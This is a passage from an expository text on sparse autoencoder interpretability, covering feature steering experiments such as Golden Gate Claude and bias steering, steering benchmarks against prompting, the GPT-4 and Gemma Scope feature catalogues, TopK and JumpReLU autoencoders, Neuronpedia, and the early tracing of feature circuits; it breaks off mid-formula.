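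The formula also shows why steering can test a feature's label. The label is based on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines, whereas the effect of steering depends mostly on the decoder's direction and on what the later layers do with it. As with the Arabic-script feature, the autoencoder's training did not guarantee that the label and the effect would agree.

Templeton and colleagues measured *v* in multiples of the highest activation the feature had reached on the autoencoder's training data, and typically tried values from −10 to 10. They usually had to go beyond the feature's natural range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever. Most steering experiments therefore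 put a model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce, so what they show a direction can cause may differ from what it does in normal use.

### A bridge, some bugs and a wrong sum

Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation led Claude 3 Sonnet to identify itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum had a milder effect. When a user asked for the best way to get to a shop down the street, the model replied "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk".

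The researchers also steered the features for errors in code and for functions that add.

| Feature and setting | Program | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Code error, 3× | Adds 1 and 2 correctly | Invented an error message |
| Code error, −5× | Same, with a misspelled variable | Gave the answer 3, as if there were no mistake |
| Code error, −5× | Same, plus a prompt for a new line of code | Rewrote the function without the mistake |
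| Addition, 5× | Multiplies 1 by 2 | Gave the answer 3 and explained that the function returns a sum |

The rewriting depended on details of the prompt. These results are still more informative than the bridge example. If the feature only made words like "error" more likely, that could explain the invented message, but not why turning the feature down yields the answer that the correct program would have given. The feature seems to affect how the model treats the program, as its label suggests.

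In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compared features with directions built from a few examples. To get a direction for secrecy, they averaged the model's activations on one or two texts about secrecy and subtracted the average for texts without it. The two methods worked about equally well for two of the seven concepts they tried, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including sycophancy, errors in code and self-improving AI, only the feature gave useful results.

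This comparison favoured the features, because the researchers had picked seven cases in which feature steering already worked. They also tuned the strength of the alternative by hand, and acknowledged that directions built from more examples might do as well or better. They believed features were mainly valuable for revealing concepts that nobody would have thought to collect examples of.

### Golden Gate Claude

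For 24 hours in May 2024, the week the paper came out, visitors to Anthropic's chat website could click a bridge logo to talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Anthropic reported that when asked how to spend $10, the model would typically recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

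A notice on the screen warned users not to expect reasonable responses. People shared their funniest conversations widely on social media. In *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it for pet pelican names, it first suggested "Golden Gate". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included Golden Gate Bridge bricks, a gallon of seawater, and a step to let the fog roll in.

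Anthropic said that being able to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. It contrasted clamping with system prompts and fine-tuning. A system prompt is text added to every conversation, which the model reads and may follow. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on more examples. Clamping changes the activations along one direction each time the model runs and leaves the text and weights unchanged, so removing the clamp restores the original model exactly.

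Golden Gate Claude's replies are informative because the researchers had already picked out the feature and labelled it based on what activates it. On their own, the replies would prove little, since a prompt telling Claude to bring up the bridge at every opportunity could produce similar ones. For this feature, the demonstration is convincing evidence that it has a causal effect and that the effect fits the label.

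Anthropic also called the change "precise" and "surgical". That describes the intervention fairly, since it altered a single feature, but it fits the consequences less well, because the change also affected unrelated answers such as the pretzel recipe. The bridge was an unusually easy case, because Templeton and colleagues had chosen the feature for its simple interpretation and success is obvious when the model keeps mentioning a bridge. A developer who wanted to make a model less biased would need a subtler effect and a way to measure it.

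### Steering away from social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, measured the effects of steering systematically rather than presenting selected examples. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and steered each at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

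They first checked how much steering damaged the model, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. With steering between −5 and 5, accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. If the scale is the same as in the earlier paper, the setting of 10 that made Claude identify as a bridge is well outside the −5 to 5 range.

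A feature could pass this test by having hardly any effect, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. But Durmus and colleagues found sizeable effects within the safe range. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. At a setting of 5, a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced the overall score on a standard test of social bias by about 3%, and the score for age bias by 17%, without making the model's answers less accurate. This is the study's most encouraging result, because a developer might want such a change.

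Other effects were harder to predict from the labels. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10%. Its label described only the topic, so it was unclear from the label whether strengthening the feature would increase or reduce bias. The same feature raised the age bias score by 13%, although it does not particularly respond to text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

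Durmus and colleagues concluded that knowing the contexts in which a feature is active does not necessarily predict how steering with it will change the model's behavior, and that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. They studied 29 features out of millions, using multiple-choice questions with only ten sampled answers each. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some of the side effects may have come from misreading the question. In a limited comparison, prompts had side effects of a similar size, so such effects are not unique to feature steering, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer steering to prompting.

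### When steering contradicts the label

Later work has found more cases in which a feature's effect does not match its label. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of Templeton and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using public dictionaries. They easily found one feature that worked as expected. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

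A feature in a later layer had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". The feature evidently represents the letters "coff", so anyone who relied on the label would have been wrong about both when it activates and what it does. Here steering exposed a bad interpretation, as it is supposed to. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so these examples show that such errors are easy to find but not how common they are.

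A label can also describe a feature's usual effect correctly but leave out other effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that they had labelled as disclaimers about being an AI. The model normally gave such disclaimers in 97% of its replies to questions about its interests. Moderately turning down the feature lowered this to 61%, as expected from the label. But the model now also used a collective "we" in every reply, up from 6%, while the text remained as varied as usual. This change was larger than the drop in disclaimers, and a test that checked only for disclaimers would have missed it.

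This may be unusual, since the researchers screened 50 features in another small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and found no further clean example, though steering strong enough to change that model's style had already degraded its writing. They also found that the usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for very short replies and repeated words, can miss serious damage. In some settings, those checks flagged nothing even though word variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

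*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes a way to predict which features will steer well. The method starts from the tokens whose logits a feature's direction raises most. A feature has a high input score if these tokens match the text that activates it, and a high output score if they match what the model generates when the feature is turned up. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Some features may mainly represent the input while others influence the output, and labels based on activating text don't distinguish between the two.

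### Comparing features with prompts

The Golden Gate Claude demonstration did not compare feature steering with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on a common test, using instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each of two layers per model, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its replies to ordinary instructions.

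A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The pretzel recipe would get a 2 for including the bridge but a low rating for following the instruction. For every steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

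| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction that another language model wrote for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights on examples | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from examples, for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
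| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 |

Templeton and colleagues had tried the difference of means with one or two examples of each kind, and thought it might do better than the features with more. With 72 of each, it did, but by a modest margin. It beat the features on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat the features on 94.5%. Wu and colleagues also used their labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, but this did not improve the steering score.

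The test put features at a disadvantage in some respects. The labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual tokens rather than broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels explain part of the result. The feature that best matches a label may also steer badly. On the other hand, the concepts came from the dictionaries' own lists, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

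Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels largely close the gap with fine-tuning. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic. If a feature was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere, they labelled it "baseball". They removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the average steering score was about as high as what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, although prompting still did better.

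This shows that some features steer the model much better than the AxBench average suggests. It is weaker evidence that features can compete with LoRA, because the two scores come from different concepts. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the old ones. Selecting the best matches also changes the task. A developer usually starts with a concept and needs a way to steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the dictionary and kept the concepts it handled well.

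Their results also complicate the claim that what activates a feature is a poor guide to its effects. Skipping the output check made only a modest difference, so features chosen only because they matched a tag mostly steered the model towards it. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball may be a better candidate than one whose few strongest activations happen to involve baseball. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

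Another group of experiments was an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so the reproduction used Llama 3.1 8B and a feature for the Eiffel Tower in a layer near the middle of the model. The useful range of steering strengths was narrow and varied with the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was repetitive gibberish.

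The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so these strengths are only about twice the natural maximum. The bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum, which for this feature would be about 48, but this model almost always produced gibberish above 20. Nobody has established why Claude 3 Sonnet could withstand much stronger steering. Larger models may be more robust, or the bridge feature may have been exceptionally good.

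The best setting for the Eiffel Tower feature scored 0.44 on 400 instructions, with ratings like those in AxBench. A system prompt telling the model to mention the tower in every reply scored 1.67. Clamping the feature produced more mentions than adding a constant, although AxBench had found the reverse for Gemma. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once was barely better than steering one, which is evidence against the idea that single features fail because each holds only a fragment of the concept.

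Prompting has an advantage in all these tests because developers train chat models to follow instructions and because the tests involve changes that are easy to ask for. Steering might still be useful where prompting isn't, such as when a model ignores an instruction or nobody can put the desired change into words. But neither AxBench nor the Eiffel Tower experiments tested such cases, and Anthropic's demonstration did not depend on one.

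### Side effects and whether they can be predicted

One natural safety use of steering is to make a model refuse more harmful requests. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tried this by amplifying features linked to refusal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports that this improved the targeted behaviour but made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Such a safety measure is hard to justify if ordinary training can achieve the same thing with less harm to the model's performance.

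Turning up features that seem to represent an ability does not necessarily improve it either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a small experiment on Gemma 3 12B steered the three features that ranked highest on a set of reasoning problems. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. According to the paper, steering results do not reliably show whether a feature represents reasoning, because earlier work had substantially raised scores on such tests with simple wording changes that did not engage any reasoning.

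To check whether an effect comes from a particular feature or just from the strength of the steering, researchers can steer equally hard in random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this with three features in Qwen3 1.7B, related to the philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. At moderate strength, turning down any one of them left answers to practical requests intact. Turning down all three sometimes produced recipes and instructions with the right layout but meaningless codes instead of content. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount.

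The control supports the claim that features have specific causal effects. It also shows that harmless-looking changes can cause damage when combined, which matters when adjusting several features at once. But the random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, so some of the damage in any strong steering experiment is probably unrelated to the feature's meaning.

Developers could avoid some of these problems if they knew in advance which features steer cleanly. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, measuring whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts and how many other features it disturbed. Statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, partly predicted both measures.

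When Duan used these predictions to choose among new features, the benefits varied by model. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia-70M, they were reliably better only in consistency, and in Llama 3.1 8B only in disturbing fewer features. The improvement in Gemma 2 2B was partial. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a developer would have to steer a sample of features in each new model before predicting the side effects of the rest. Duan measured small pushes at a single token, so a feature chosen this way could still cause problems when a developer holds it at several times its maximum activation through a whole conversation.

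## Feature catalogues for GPT-4 and Gemma 2

In the summer of 2024, soon after Golden Gate Claude, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published large feature catalogues. OpenAI's covered one layer of GPT-4, whose weights are private, like Claude 3 Sonnet's. Google DeepMind's covered every layer of two smaller Gemma 2 models that anyone could download, so outsiders could choose what to study.

### A fixed number of active features

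In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. They chose this layer because they expected one near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

With an L1 penalty, researchers can't set the number of active features directly. They have to try different penalties and see what L0 results, which is expensive for a dictionary of this size. Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, a rule from 2013 that keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

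*c* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*))

Here *x* is the activation, *W* is the encoder's weight matrix and *b* is a bias. The training loss is only the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², because the rule guarantees sparsity.

Dropping the L1 penalty also removes shrinkage. To check this, the researchers kept each token's active features fixed and searched for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders, the best values tended to be larger than the encoder's, as expected if the L1 penalty shrinks activations. For TopK autoencoders, they were not systematically larger or smaller.

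TopK gives every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated its context, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

### Fewer dead features

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in the researchers' experiments died. Two changes prevented most of this. First, each feature's encoder direction started out equal to its decoder direction. Second, the researchers used the dead features with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct whatever the live features had missed. They added the error of this second reconstruction to the loss with a small weight, which gave the dead features a gradient. The second change took only about 10% more compute.

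In the GPT-4 dictionary, 7% of features were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary by the same definition. The GPT-4 dictionary therefore had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's, which was about twice the size.

### A floor under the error

Templeton and colleagues had chosen dictionary sizes by looking for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Gao and colleagues called this approach "arguably unprincipled", because a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily even if its features are no better. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

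They also trained dictionaries until the error stopped falling, which shows the best reconstruction their method can reach at each size, though they didn't have enough compute to do this for the largest one. From smaller runs on GPT-4, they fitted a formula for the final error. One part of it shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the other depends only on *k*:

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The error is measured relative to that of always predicting the average activation. For *k* = 32, even an unlimited dictionary would have an error of about 0.20, leaving about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Limiting the dictionary to 16 million features would add only about 0.10. Increasing *k* to 128 lowers the minimum error only to about 0.18.

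These figures assume that the formula holds well beyond the sizes the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that some of the activation might be unstructured noise. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues later found in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 also suggests that bigger dictionaries alone will not explain everything.

### 98.2% or 10%?

The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on loss recovered, the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used. But the measure's baseline, already weak, is even weaker here, because setting the residual stream to zero erases the output of every earlier layer. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 then scores 98.2%, although a rise of 0.18 is large for a language model.

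Gao and colleagues proposed measuring the quality of reconstructions by how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This is much more informative than the 98.2% figure. Much of what GPT-4 had gained from the extra compute was missing from the reconstructions, though this does not mean that GPT-4 then behaved like a particular smaller model.

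OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. The paper found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### Other ways to judge a dictionary

Gao and colleagues also tested the features themselves, since accurate reconstruction wasn't the goal. In one test, they used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. TopK features generally did better than ReLU features, and both did much better than single dimensions of the residual stream. In GPT-4, the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, even without labels. But the test covers only features that people already expected to find, and Gao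 and colleagues acknowledged that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

A second test removed features from GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how widely each removal changed the logits of the current and following tokens. Removing a feature was equivalent to changing 10–14% of these logits, compared with about 60% for removing a dimension of the residual stream. Effects on fewer logits are easier to describe, but they may not match the feature's label.

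Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests. Raising *k* made features harder to explain with simple token patterns but improved the other two results. At *k* = 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, those improvements reversed.

The features also varied in quality. Some in GPT-4 responded to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But when the researchers looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, many features were not monosemantic, especially in GPT-4. The autoencoder processed only 64 tokens at a time, which may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

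### JumpReLU

Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced TopK's fixed number with a threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own threshold *θ*, which training adjusts. If *z* is the encoder's reading for a feature,

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* > *θ*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a dictionary has four features. On one token, only the first two are actually active, at 3 and 2. On another, only the first is active, at 3. The readings from the other features are interference from overlapping directions.

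| Rule | Readings 3, 2, 0.4, −0.6 | Readings 3, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 2, 0.4, 0 | 3, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with *θ* = 0.5 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU lets small false readings through. Lowering the biases removes them, but also makes the true readings too small. TopK handles the first token correctly but has to keep a false reading on the second, and it would drop a true one if three features were active. JumpReLU handles both tokens correctly, but the example favours it because no false reading is above the threshold.

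The training loss penalises the number of active features directly:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*c*‖₀

where ‖*c*‖₀ is the number of active features on the token. Two active features cost 2*λ* whatever their values, so training gains nothing by shrinking them. If the features' directions are perpendicular, leaving out a feature with activation *s* adds *s*² to the error and saves *λ*, so the feature is worth keeping if *s* is above √*λ*. With *λ* = 0.25, that gives the threshold of 0.5 in the example.

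Because L0 changes in jumps, a single token provides no gradient for adjusting a threshold. Over many tokens, though, raising a threshold slightly excludes a few readings that were just above it, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of this average from readings in a narrow window around each threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Gated autoencoders with the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK autoencoders. Gated autoencoders, an earlier design by the same team, decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five people rated 405 features without knowing which design each came from, and found the three designs about equally interpretable.

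An automated test gave similar results, but the language model in that test predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write its descriptions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the descriptions apply to new text.

JumpReLU and TopK both produced a few features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be less interpretable. Fewer than 80 of the 131,072 features in a dictionary were this active. The researchers fairly called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

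### Every layer of an open model

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models. In each layer of the two smaller models, they trained autoencoders at three sites: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the residual stream after the MLP layer.

| Model | Where | Features in each standard dictionary |
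|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 layers, three sites in each | 16,384 or 65,536 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 layers, three sites in each | 16,384 or 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream in three layers | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream in three layers | 16,384 or 131,072 |

The first two rows account for 408 dictionaries. The release also includes dictionaries of about a million features for three layers in each of the two smaller models, and dictionaries in a range of sizes for one layer of each, so that others could study feature splitting. The release contains more than 2,000 autoencoders if versions with different sparsity are counted separately.

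Training the dictionaries took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports that this was about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of the English Wikipedia. They reused the activations many times to train different dictionaries, and storing them for weeks was at least ten times cheaper than running the model again.

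Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, about as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary if its dead features are counted. But Gemma Scope's features are spread over more than 200 places, whereas Anthropic's were all for one layer. Lieberum and colleagues noted that many of Gemma Scope's features probably overlap, which is unsurprising because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. Gemma Scope therefore covers far more of a model than the other two catalogues, but it did not bring anyone closer to a complete list of the features in a single layer.

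### Letting outsiders choose the target

Anthropic and OpenAI had each studied one layer of a closed model. Gao and colleagues released their code, dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a website for viewing GPT-4 features, but outsiders could not run GPT-4 with its dictionary or change a feature and see the result. Gemma Scope let them do both at any layer.

Lieberum and colleagues considered full coverage essential for studying how features in different layers work together. They also published a list of open problems, such as how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers, what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and whether autoencoders find a model's "true" concepts. The project covered a whole model, but many of its intended uses were studies of a single behaviour. Unlike in 2022, researchers could start such studies with a ready-made list of features.

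Some of the first results were criticisms of sparse dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found the "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short" in a Gemma Scope dictionary, and Engels and colleagues used Gemma 2 dictionaries to study nonlinear error. Outside researchers could not have run these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) addresses the fine-tuning question, drawing on Gemma Scope's successor.

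The catalogue is less reliable for some kinds of text than others. Among the collections Lieberum and colleagues tested, using the autoencoders' reconstructions harmed predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspected that Europarl had the worst results because the autoencoders had trained mostly on English. But dictionaries trained on the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version, judging by the effect on prediction loss.

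### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger collection for Gemma 3, the next generation of models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both ordinary and chat versions. Standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and sizes reach up to a million at four depths in each model. According to Google DeepMind's website announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

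The new dictionaries address several known faults. An extra penalty on features that activate too often can eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens. To reduce absorption, the team used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations reasonably well by itself. A general feature in that part must therefore activate even where a more specific feature later in the dictionary also applies. For the chat models, the team continued training the dictionaries on the models' own replies to users' prompts. The release also includes tools for tracing circuits across several layers.

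By then, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still hoped the release would be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues were more interested in debugging strange behaviour than in designing new autoencoders.

### Searching millions of features

The main public index of sparse autoencoder features is Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It began as a place for volunteers to explain neurons, and in 2024 Neuronpedia announced that it was shifting its focus to sparse autoencoders. It hosted the public demonstrations of both Gemma Scope releases, and in 2026 users could search more than 50 million features and other directions on it, including ones for Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

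Users can search in two main ways. They can enter a phrase such as "online scams" and get features whose descriptions have a similar meaning, or they can enter a passage of text, and the site runs a model on it and lists the most active features. The second method works even if a feature's description is wrong or missing, but the user has to think of a suitable passage.

Each feature has a page on Neuronpedia showing the text that activates it most, the tokens it makes more likely, and how often it is active. Users can also test a feature on their own text. Someone who doubts the label "references to coffee", for instance, could check whether the feature also activates on "coffin". Researchers can load private dictionaries into their own copy of Neuronpedia.

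Gao and colleagues used a third method, which starts from the model's output. They wrote a prompt, chose some next tokens they wanted and some they didn't, and calculated which active features most favoured the wanted tokens. In GPT-2 small, they quickly found a profanity feature this way. Turning the feature down made the model swear much less, though it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt.

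### Where the descriptions fail

Searching for features by phrase requires written descriptions, and only language models can write them for millions of features. This has become affordable. EleutherAI estimated that an open model could describe GPT-2's features for $1,300, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could describe them somewhat better for $8,500.

The most common warning about these descriptions is that they are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores highly on OpenAI's earlier test because it covers every case in which the feature is active. But it also covers "bus stop", where the feature is inactive. The test rarely reveals this mistake because few randomly chosen passages contain "stop". The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

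A good description of a feature covers the cases where the feature is active (recall) and only those cases (precision). Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns. The method takes a passage that activates the feature, cuts words from the beginning while the feature stays active, and then checks which of the remaining words can be replaced. In two published examples, one feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Token patterns can't capture abstract features, so a low score may be due to the method as much as the feature.

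These patterns did allow a strict test that Bricken and colleagues had found too resource-intensive, which replaces real activations with predicted ones. Running GPT-2 small on activations predicted from the patterns gave better predictions than an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. That is a low standard, but unlike loss recovered, the test measures only what the explanations capture.

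For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues had a language model read a description of a feature and decide which passages in a shuffled list activated that feature. This test penalises overly broad descriptions only if the list includes passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it had no good way to check whether interpretations were valid, and these tests have only partly solved that problem.

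### Maps instead of search boxes

Searching by phrase or by passage requires users to have something in mind, which is a problem for finding features that nobody thought to look for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that finding features has become a bigger obstacle than learning them. Their tool, Concept Explorer, arranges features on a map that users can zoom into, from broad groups down to single features.

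The researchers tried the tool on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini described each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, and the tool placed features with similar descriptions close together on a map. Within a large group of punctuation features, the researchers found a rare one for dashes and list markers. They looked for such rare features in small or isolated groups on the map, without searching for a particular topic.

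The map shows how similar the descriptions are but doesn't directly show the features' directions or effects, so a mistake in the descriptions can create a group that doesn't exist in the model. This may have happened with one of the smaller groups that Marcílio-Jr and Eler report, which contains "placeholder markers" in double angle brackets. The prompt to GPT-5 mini marked each active token with these brackets, and several of the resulting descriptions mention them as part of what the feature detects. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also used far fewer features than Gemma Scope has, and did not test whether people find more with the map than with a search box.

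Another recent tool on Neuronpedia explains activations without a dictionary. In the demonstrations for *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a user picks a token in a conversation and gets an English explanation of the model's activation there. The user does not have to search millions of features, but the tool explains only one activation at a time and does not produce a list of what the model can represent.

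## Building circuits out of dictionary features

Many researchers who built feature catalogues, including Gemma Scope, intended the features to be used as parts of circuits. Because a circuit explains a particular behaviour, researchers went back to choosing behaviours to study, but now explained them using features instead of attention heads or neurons.

### Which features led to this answer?

Templeton and colleagues tried this with one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked for the features that made it prefer "sad" to "happy" as the next word. Switching off every active feature in turn takes a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. A quicker method is to estimate each feature's effect as

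attribution of feature *i* = *c*ᵢ × (*g* · *f*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the feature's activation and *f*ᵢ is its direction. The gradient *g* measures how quickly the gap between the logits of "sad" and "happy" changes as the residual stream moves in any direction. If a feature has an activation of 3, and each unit along its direction widens the gap by 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. This estimates how much the gap would shrink without the feature, and it would be exact if the later layers responded linearly. To check the estimates, the researchers set each active feature to zero and ran the rest of the model. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.8.

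The two features with the largest effects respond to sadness and to people wanting to be alone. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", so Claude had apparently begun to infer John's mood by the middle of the model. Ranking features by activation was less informative, as it favoured features for the word "alone" and for "be" in phrases like "want to be".

In a second prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt. When the model had to name the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

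Templeton and colleagues called this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method found only features describing the input or the output. They suspected that the intermediate steps happened in layers their dictionary didn't cover.

### A feature circuit for subject–verb agreement

Two months earlier, Marks, Rager and colleagues had traced features through a whole model in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used Pythia-70M, which is small enough that they could train dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

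Their main behaviour was making verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The teacher" calls for "is" and "The teachers" calls for "are". Let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the model reads "The teacher" but the feature has the activation it would have had on "The teachers". This is activation patching again, and it is too slow for hundreds of thousands of features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effect as

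(gradient of *m* with respect to the feature) × (*a*′ − *a*)

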